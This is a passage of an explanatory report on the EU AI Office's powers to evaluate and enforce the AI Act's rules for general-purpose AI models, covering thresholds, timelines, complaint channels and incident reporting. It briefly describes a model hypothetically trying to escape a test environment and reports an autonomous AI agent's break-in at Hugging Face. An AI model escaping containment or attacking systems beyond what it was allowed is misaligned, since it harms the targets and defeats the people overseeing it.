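# The EU AI Office's powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models and enforce the AI Act

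## The obligations, the companies they bind and the body that enforces them

The Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2024 is the European Union's main law on AI and applies in every member state. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and those rules vary with how the product is used. Chapter V instead places duties on the companies that provide the models underneath these products. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the European Commission dated March 2025, explains that these duties apply however the model is later used. The Commission, which is the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office.

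### General-purpose models and their providers

*Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems and applications. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are clear examples. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the Commission issued guidelines in 2025 with a rule of thumb, summarised in its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can produce text or speech, or generate images or video from a text prompt. That is about the amount of computation developers typically need to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission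 treats the figure only as an indicator, so a model above it may be too narrow to count, and a model below it may count if it is versatile enough.

The guidelines are not law, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently has to be ready to defend its reading in court.

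A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission interprets this to include offering the model as a download, through a cloud service, inside an app, or through an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model).

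A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on a model. Article 3 includes companies that build on their own models, but the term matters mostly for those that build on another company's. If a start-up in Lisbon builds a legal research tool on one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI is the model provider and the start-up is the downstream provider.

Many such firms also fine-tune the model for their own purposes. The Commission considers them providers of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 further operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Even above the threshold, the firm only has to document its own changes and the new training data.

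### Systemic risk

Chapter V has two tiers, and the upper one is for models with systemic risk. Article 3's definition covers risks that come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* that the Commission's list of what providers must address includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

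The European Commission's text of *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter this tier. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the indicator for being a general-purpose model. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies allocate computing power well before a large training run, so they will often know before training has finished.

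The provider can use that notification to argue that its model should not be in the upper tier, for instance because it is less capable than expected from its training. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company cannot delay them by arguing a weak case.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal warning from a panel of scientists. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the criteria include the number of users, scalability, access to tools and the results of capability evaluations. Article 52, which Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter V*, also lets the Commission designate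 a systemic-risk model that it discovers without having been notified.

Training computation is a crude proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware lets developers train unremarkable models that exceed it. Designation addresses the first problem and the provider's right to contest classification addresses the second, but both require someone to assess models individually. The Act also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

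### What providers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*:

- to write technical documentation on the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- to give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations;
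- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission when it uses its powers. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there.

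Developers of open-source models have fewer obligations. They need not write the technical documentation, inform downstream providers or appoint a representative if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and they publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) along with information on architecture and use. They must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

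*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places further obligations on providers in the upper tier. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

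Article 55 sets no figure for how much testing is enough or how low a risk has to be. Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 in which independent experts, after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, set out how a provider can meet Articles 53 and 55. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, though this creates no legal presumption that it complies; one that does not sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, has a much longer list of signatories and nothing to do with Chapter V.)

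### Why American and Chinese companies must comply

Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou therefore have the same duties towards customers in Europe as Mistral in Paris.

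The obligations also apply to a company that sells only a finished product. If it builds its model into its own chatbot and releases the chatbot in Europe, the model counts as placed on the market too. Models that a company uses purely internally are exempt if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, but the Commission's questions and answers make clear that systemic-risk models cannot benefit from this exception. The position is less clear for a developer that sells its model only outside the EU, to a customer that then builds it into a product for Europeans. By the same reasoning, the obligations could reach that developer as well, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act.

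Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market (the research exemption), though not testing in real-world conditions. This is in tension with some upper-tier duties that plainly concern development. A provider must notify the Commission of a model that is still in training, and must assess risks that stem from development. The Commission acknowledged the overlap in 2025 and said it expected talks with providers to begin early in development, but it did not say precisely where the exemption ends.

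### The AI Office and the national authorities

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal existence of its own. Under Article 3, it is a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. When the Office asks OpenAI for documents, the request is legally the Commission's, and a company that contests a fine in court is challenging a Commission decision.

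*Article 88*, in activeMind.legal's reproduction, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", which covers general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. *Recital 162*, in the European Commission's text, gives the reason as making the best use of expertise gathered at EU level. A national authority that suspects a model provider of breaking the rules cannot open a Chapter V case itself, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority needs this for its own tasks.

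Market surveillance authorities in each member state police most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does the same for the EU's own institutions. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that became law in July, as a further centralisation of enforcement. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, as amended, the AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of the very large platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. National authorities still supervise systems of the first kind in some sensitive fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's text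 of *Article 75a*, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, and these are separate from its powers over models.

The AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model inside it. If a Dutch company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, a Dutch authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the Dutch authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it cannot obtain information about the model, it can ask the Office to enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant.

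The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, before testing a model. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert, and the Commission can appoint experts from the panel to test models on its behalf.

### The powers in outline

The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. *Article 92*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Office test a model for compliance only if the information it has requested proves insufficient, but lets it test for systemic risk without that step. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, a provider can be ordered to mitigate a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.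 Under the Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that refuses documents, access to its model or a requested measure can be fined for the refusal alone. The table also draws on Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* and, for the subjects of Articles 90 and 91, on Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 89 | The AI Office monitors providers' compliance; downstream providers can lodge complaints |
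| 90 | The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information from a provider |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and request access to it, including source code |
| 93 | The Commission can request compliance measures, risk mitigation, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
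| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements |

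## When the obligations and the enforcement powers took effect

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter V applies to newly released general-purpose models |
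| 20 July 2026 | The Commission adopts the procedural regulation |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, test models, order changes and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | The procedural regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
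| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI systems in regulated products |

The one-year gap comes from Article 113, under which the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 but some parts apply earlier. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* includes Chapter V among the parts that started in August 2025, along with the chapter on the AI Office and the AI Board and the chapter on penalties "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for model providers. The powers to demand documents, test models and order changes are in Chapter IX, which Article 113 does not bring forward. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that postponing the fines aligned them with these powers.

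The procedural regulation sets the rules for evaluations and fining proceedings. The Commission published it on 21 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). That was eight days after the Commission's powers took effect. The delay probably made little difference, since the Commission can request documents without these rules and no fining case could have progressed far in a week.

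### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days before the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. Its most urgent purpose was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment had been due to apply on that date and now apply from December 2027. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text signed on 8 July, attribute the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

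The Omnibus also gave the Office the wider role in supervising AI systems described above, including systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. For example, the Office normally supervises an app that a subsidiary builds on its parent's model. This role took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology legislation.

For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, seal records, and impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it complies. The Omnibus added no comparable powers for models. It did not change Articles 88 to 94, Article 101, the start dates for Chapter V, or the extra time for older models. Within Chapter V, it changed only the rules on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a binding legal act and instead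 publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

### The year without enforcement

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of new models had legal duties that the European Commission could not enforce. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission said it expected providers to "informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff during this period. The Office would help them comply, especially if they had signed the Code of Practice. The guidelines, as quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach".

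The Commission had some formal powers that year. It could designate a model as posing systemic risk, because that power is in Chapter V, and it could ask for a model's technical documentation, which Article 53 obliges providers to hand over. A provider that refused would have broken the law, but the Commission could not force it to comply or fine it. The Commission also could not insist on testing a model or order a company to withdraw one.

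The Commission could still act under other laws. In January 2026, it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with the chatbot Grok spread on X, Help Net Security reported.

### The dispute over Mythos

The limits of informal collaboration became visible in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web, these were at first about 40 American companies and some government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, but no EU institution had access to it.

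In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. At the hearing, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed that talks with the company had not led to access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Sioli noted that Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice and would come under the Office's jurisdiction on 2 August.

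OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the offer and contrasted it with the "four to five meetings" held with Anthropic, which had not reached the stage of discussing access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. But he said that once the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

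It was not certain that the duties in Chapter V applied to Mythos. They depend on a provider placing its model on the EU market, and Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, most of them American. Sioli spoke of what Anthropic should do if it released the model to the general public. Whether a restricted programme counts as placing a model on the market depends on who in the EU receives it and on what terms. Even with its powers in force, the Commission might have had to argue that they covered Mythos.

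Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, and the talks turned to how the EU would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. A US government order of 12 June, reported by DW, barred foreign nationals from accessing Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Mythos 5 was at first available again only to approved American organisations.

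On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had received the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra only a week earlier, whereas Mythos took five months from its announcement to reach ENISA. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1.

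It is hard to credit the new powers with this result. Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before they took effect, and the American order accounts for part of the delay. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that the Commission had not said whether pressure led to the access, but still presented the outcome as one of the first examples of the AI Act at work. That seems too generous, because Regnier attributed the access to "constructive collaboration", and ENISA's defensive testing is different from an evaluation by the AI Office under Article 92.

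### Three models on 1 December 2026

The Commission has since sent its first information requests. The duties it can enforce depend on when a provider released its model. The examples here are three invented models, Alder (released in March 2025), Birch (October 2025) and Cedar (September 2026), all trained with more than 10^25 operations and on sale in the EU.

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, providers of models from before 2 August 2025, such as Alder, "shall take the necessary steps in order to comply" by 2 August 2027. On 1 December 2026, Alder's provider therefore does not yet need a training summary, technical documentation or a risk assessment, and the Commission cannot fine it for lacking them. White & Case's *EU AI Act enforcement timeline* (2024) also gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for such models. If the provider withdraws Alder before then, it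 may never need these documents.

It is less clear whether the provider must answer an information request about Alder now. The extra time covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", which could include the duty to answer. But the Commission's power to request information has applied since August 2026, and Article 113 makes no exception for older models. A provider that refused would rely on an untested argument, and Article 101 allows fines for the refusal itself.

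Birch's provider has had to meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 since the day it released the model. If it never published a training summary, the infringement is still going on, so the Commission can fine it, at least for the period since 2 August 2026. It is uncertain whether the ten months before that date can increase the fine.

If Birch's provider published the summary in May 2026, seven months late, the whole infringement would have taken place while the Commission had no power to fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if it continued, from its end. The regulation contains no exception for conduct before August 2026. On those rules alone, the provider could face a fine until May 2031.

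A limitation period only sets when a power expires, however, and does not show that the power covered the conduct. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of an offence, and the EU courts have applied the same principle to fines in competition law. Birch's provider could argue that the applicable fine in May 2026 was zero. The Commission could answer that the duty was binding and that Article 101 had been public since 2024, so the provider knew fines were coming. The provider seems to have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question.

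Many breaches of Chapter V are omissions, such as a missing document or an unreported incident, and these arguably continue until the provider corrects them. The problem should therefore arise only when a provider corrected the failure before August 2026.

Every duty has applied to **Cedar** since its release, and the Commission can fine any breach since then. Only the duty to notify can start earlier, while a model is still in training. If Cedar's provider knew in May 2026 that the model would pass the threshold and did not notify the Commission, its failure began before the enforcement powers took effect. If it still had not notified the Commission in September, the Commission could fine it for at least the period after the powers took effect, as with Birch's provider and the missing summary.

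### New versions of old models

The extra time for older models is harder to apply when a provider keeps developing one. Suppose Alder's provider trains it further and releases the result in November 2025 as Alder 1.5. If Alder 1.5 counts as the same model, the provider has until August 2027 to comply. If it counts as a new model, the duties have applied since November 2025, and the Commission can now fine the provider for continuing breaches.

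*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, covers two simpler cases. If the original and the modified version both came out before 2 August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply. If both came out afterwards, neither gets extra time. Alder 1.5 fits neither case, because the original came out before that date and the modified version came out after it.

Under the Act, a high-risk AI system already on the market before the rules begin stays outside most of them until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus explains in some detail how to apply this test. The paragraph on older models has no such test, and the legislators did not add one when they amended the rest of Article 111 in 2026. A provider could infer that changes to a model never end the extra time. The Commission could reply that a company could then keep training a March 2025 model and avoid the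 duties until August 2027.

The Commission's one-third threshold for fine-tuning might serve as a guide, but the Commission devised it for downstream firms that modify someone else's model. It does not settle what happens when a developer updates its own.

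## How warnings and complaints reach the AI Office

The AI Office has to learn of a possible breach before it can act, but it can look for breaches itself without waiting for a complaint. Article 89, in ai-act-law.eu's text, lets the Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers, so it could start an inquiry in response to a newspaper story.

The scientific panel, companies that build on models, members of the public, insiders and national authorities each have a separate channel for bringing problems to the AI Office. Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents to it. Only an alert from the scientific panel obliges the Office to decide within a set time whether to use its powers over a model.

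### The scientific panel

The panel has 60 members, the maximum under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The Commission called for candidates in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Office therefore had no panel to warn it about providers during the first ten months in which they had duties.

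Panel members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. The Commission chooses them for their expertise in subjects such as testing models, cyberattacks and measuring training computation, but it also has to balance nationalities. Each country in the EU or the rest of the European Economic Area gets between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The Commission's list of members includes 11 people from elsewhere, among them Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work on policy at OpenAI.

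During their term, panel members may not work for a provider of AI models or systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably be seen as compromising them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules. The rules do not exclude a provider's former employees. They are less clear about an expert whose employer tests models for a provider, because the employer holds the contract. Such an expert would probably have to declare the connection, and the panel's secretariat would have to manage the conflict.

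The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. Its members recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. The AI Office runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Commission also assigns members to tasks, which can include testing a model on its behalf.

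### Qualified alerts

Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.

The panel could use the risk ground if, for example, it found that a newly released model could reliably break into a type of control system common in European power stations, even if nobody had been harmed yet. The ground covers any general-purpose model, but the rule on an alert's contents refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", which leaves a small doubt about whether the panel can issue such alerts for models in the lower tier.

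The classification ground is useful for models that belong in the upper tier but are not in it. A developer might use slightly less than 10^25 operations to train a model that matches the best ones, or might pass that threshold and fail to notify the Commission. In either case, an alert can lead the Commission to designate the model.

Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time. If at least three of them ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise hearings with outsiders. But the panel needs the Office's help to see a company's internal documents. The member in charge of the task, called the rapporteur, must first get authorisation from a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to have the Commission request the documents, and can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. It can also withhold documents it has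 obtained if it sees a security risk. Pay could be another obstacle, because the Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office requested, not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of all members, which means 31 of the 60. The implementing regulation allows for votes by silence procedure, in which members who do not object normally count as agreeing, and this could make a majority much easier to reach. The alert must:

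- identify a point of contact at the provider;
- describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons;
- include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information it gathered itself.

The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. The Office can delay this deadline by asking the panel for more information at any time before it decides, because the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it.

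The Office must inform the AI Board before taking any of these steps, but it does not need the Board's consent. If it goes ahead, the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures.

The Commission also does not have to act on an alert, because Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers. Recital 163, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, says alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals only help to interpret a law. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons for this or to tell the Board, although it must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents.

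The Commission also gains no new powers from an alert, since it can already request information from a provider or evaluate a systemic-risk model without one. An alert is useful because it forces a decision and creates a record. If 31 experts had warned in writing that a model was dangerous, the Commission would later struggle to explain why it had closed the case.

No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none, but it lists a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far humans can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel may have issued an alert confidentially, because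 the regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets, but does not mention publishing alerts.

### Complaints from downstream providers

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model provider has broken the rules. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints just before its enforcement powers began (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The company emails the Office a form, in which it must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, name a contact at the model provider, describe the facts and say which provisions it thinks the model provider infringed. It should attach evidence where it can.

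If the developer will not explain its model's known limitations to the Lisbon start-up with the legal research tool, the start-up could complain under Article 53, using its unanswered emails as evidence. It could also allege that the developer had neglected its safety testing or failed to report an incident, but it would rarely have evidence of either, because testing and reporting happen inside the developer.

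The Commission promises to examine what it receives and to tell complainants if their complaint is ineligible or outside its remit. It has not set a deadline for a decision and does not promise to open an inquiry.

The start-up also cannot complain anonymously. According to PPC Land, a provider accused in a complaint can get access to the file as part of its rights of defence, and the Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing it. A small firm that depends on one supplier's model may well prefer to keep quiet or switch suppliers.

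### Complaints from the public

Anyone can complain through a separate tool, described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* lists consumers, companies and public interest organisations among the possible users. Complainants must give their names, a detailed description and the country where the incident occurred. With the complainant's consent, the Office may pass the complaint to a national authority.

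The tool covers only AI systems that the Office alone supervises, such as ChatGPT or an AI feature inside a very large online platform. The Commission expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers, so a ChatGPT user can complain about the chatbot but not about the model inside it.

This leaves some of the people most affected by a model with no formal way to complain. For example, a newspaper publisher may believe that a developer ignored its copyright notice when collecting training data. Unless the publisher also builds a product on the developer's model, it cannot use either complaint channel, including the right to lodge a complaint under Article 89. It can still write to the Office, which may act on its own initiative.

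### Whistleblowers

The Office launched an anonymous channel for insiders at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can use any official EU language to report breaches by model providers and by providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises. The secure inbox in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them upload documents, follow the progress of their report and answer the Office's questions without revealing who they are.

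The whistleblower tool was open for eight months before its users had legal protection. At the launch, the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement were not yet legally protected from retaliation by their employer, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has provided that protection for reports about the AI Act. But the directive works through member states' national laws, and many of the people with the most important information work in California. It is uncertain how much the directive would help those with American contracts.

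The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for such a channel in July 2025. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for it to match national whistleblowing channels, including on response times. In its description of the tool, the Commission promises confidentiality and progress updates but gives no deadline for a response.

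### Requests from national authorities

A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. Article 88, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, does not set a deadline for the Commission to reply or require it to agree.

National authorities can also ask for the scientific panel's help with their own cases. The Office screens each request within two weeks, considering how much time the experts have, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints three panel members to help.

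Some countries were slow to set up the authorities that would make such requests. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

### Serious-incident reports

Providers of systemic-risk models must report on themselves. Under Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their reports must also cover "possible corrective measures" and go to national authorities where appropriate. The Act does not put a number of days on "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice does for its signatories:

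| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

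A signatory must report a serious incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The signatory may exceed the deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the provider's response. A root cause analysis can come later. The provider must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

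The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models badly could report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. To limit this, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents to them or to the Office.

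Near misses are a larger gap, because signatories report them only as part of a pattern connected to an actual serious incident. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a model tried to break out of a test environment and failed, that alone would not trigger a report, although it might be a more useful warning than many incidents that must be reported.

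Companies also have less guidance on these reports than on those for high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems and does not cover the duty in Article 55.

### Dependence on what companies disclose

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, showed how much the Office relies on the companies it supervises. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Fortune, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed on its website that its own models were responsible, according to Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member.

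Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the Office to use its powers more actively, Gao reports. Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, shortly after Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. They told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

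If the officials' account is accurate, Benifei was wrong about how the Commission found out. But the officials did not say how far in advance or in how much detail the companies had briefed them, so OpenAI might have told the Commission before Hugging Face's disclosure or only before its own post. Benifei's broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because even by the officials' account the Commission depended on the companies to tell it.

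The briefings did not give the Office enough information. By October it had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and had sent them information requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission was asking them how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). If the companies had to file full incident reports, those reports should have contained these basic facts.

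Sources disagree about whether the reporting rules covered the break-in. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside them because of the research exemption. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, argues that the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had a duty to report serious incidents because the model was already on sale in Europe.

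Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, so in this case the victim could report it. But victims have no formal channel for complaining about a model unless they also build products on it.

In an open letter in November, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about computing power and test results. This would help the Office catch false statements, but it would help less with incidents that a company never mentions and that harm nobody outside it. The Office would probably have to rely on a whistleblower to learn about those.

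## Requests for documents and information

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this power "the foundation of the enforcement architecture", because the AI Office needs reliable information about a model before it can judge whether the provider is complying.

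Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the Commission can use its powers over models, including requests for documents and information, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, so a request is not in itself an accusation.

### Structured dialogue

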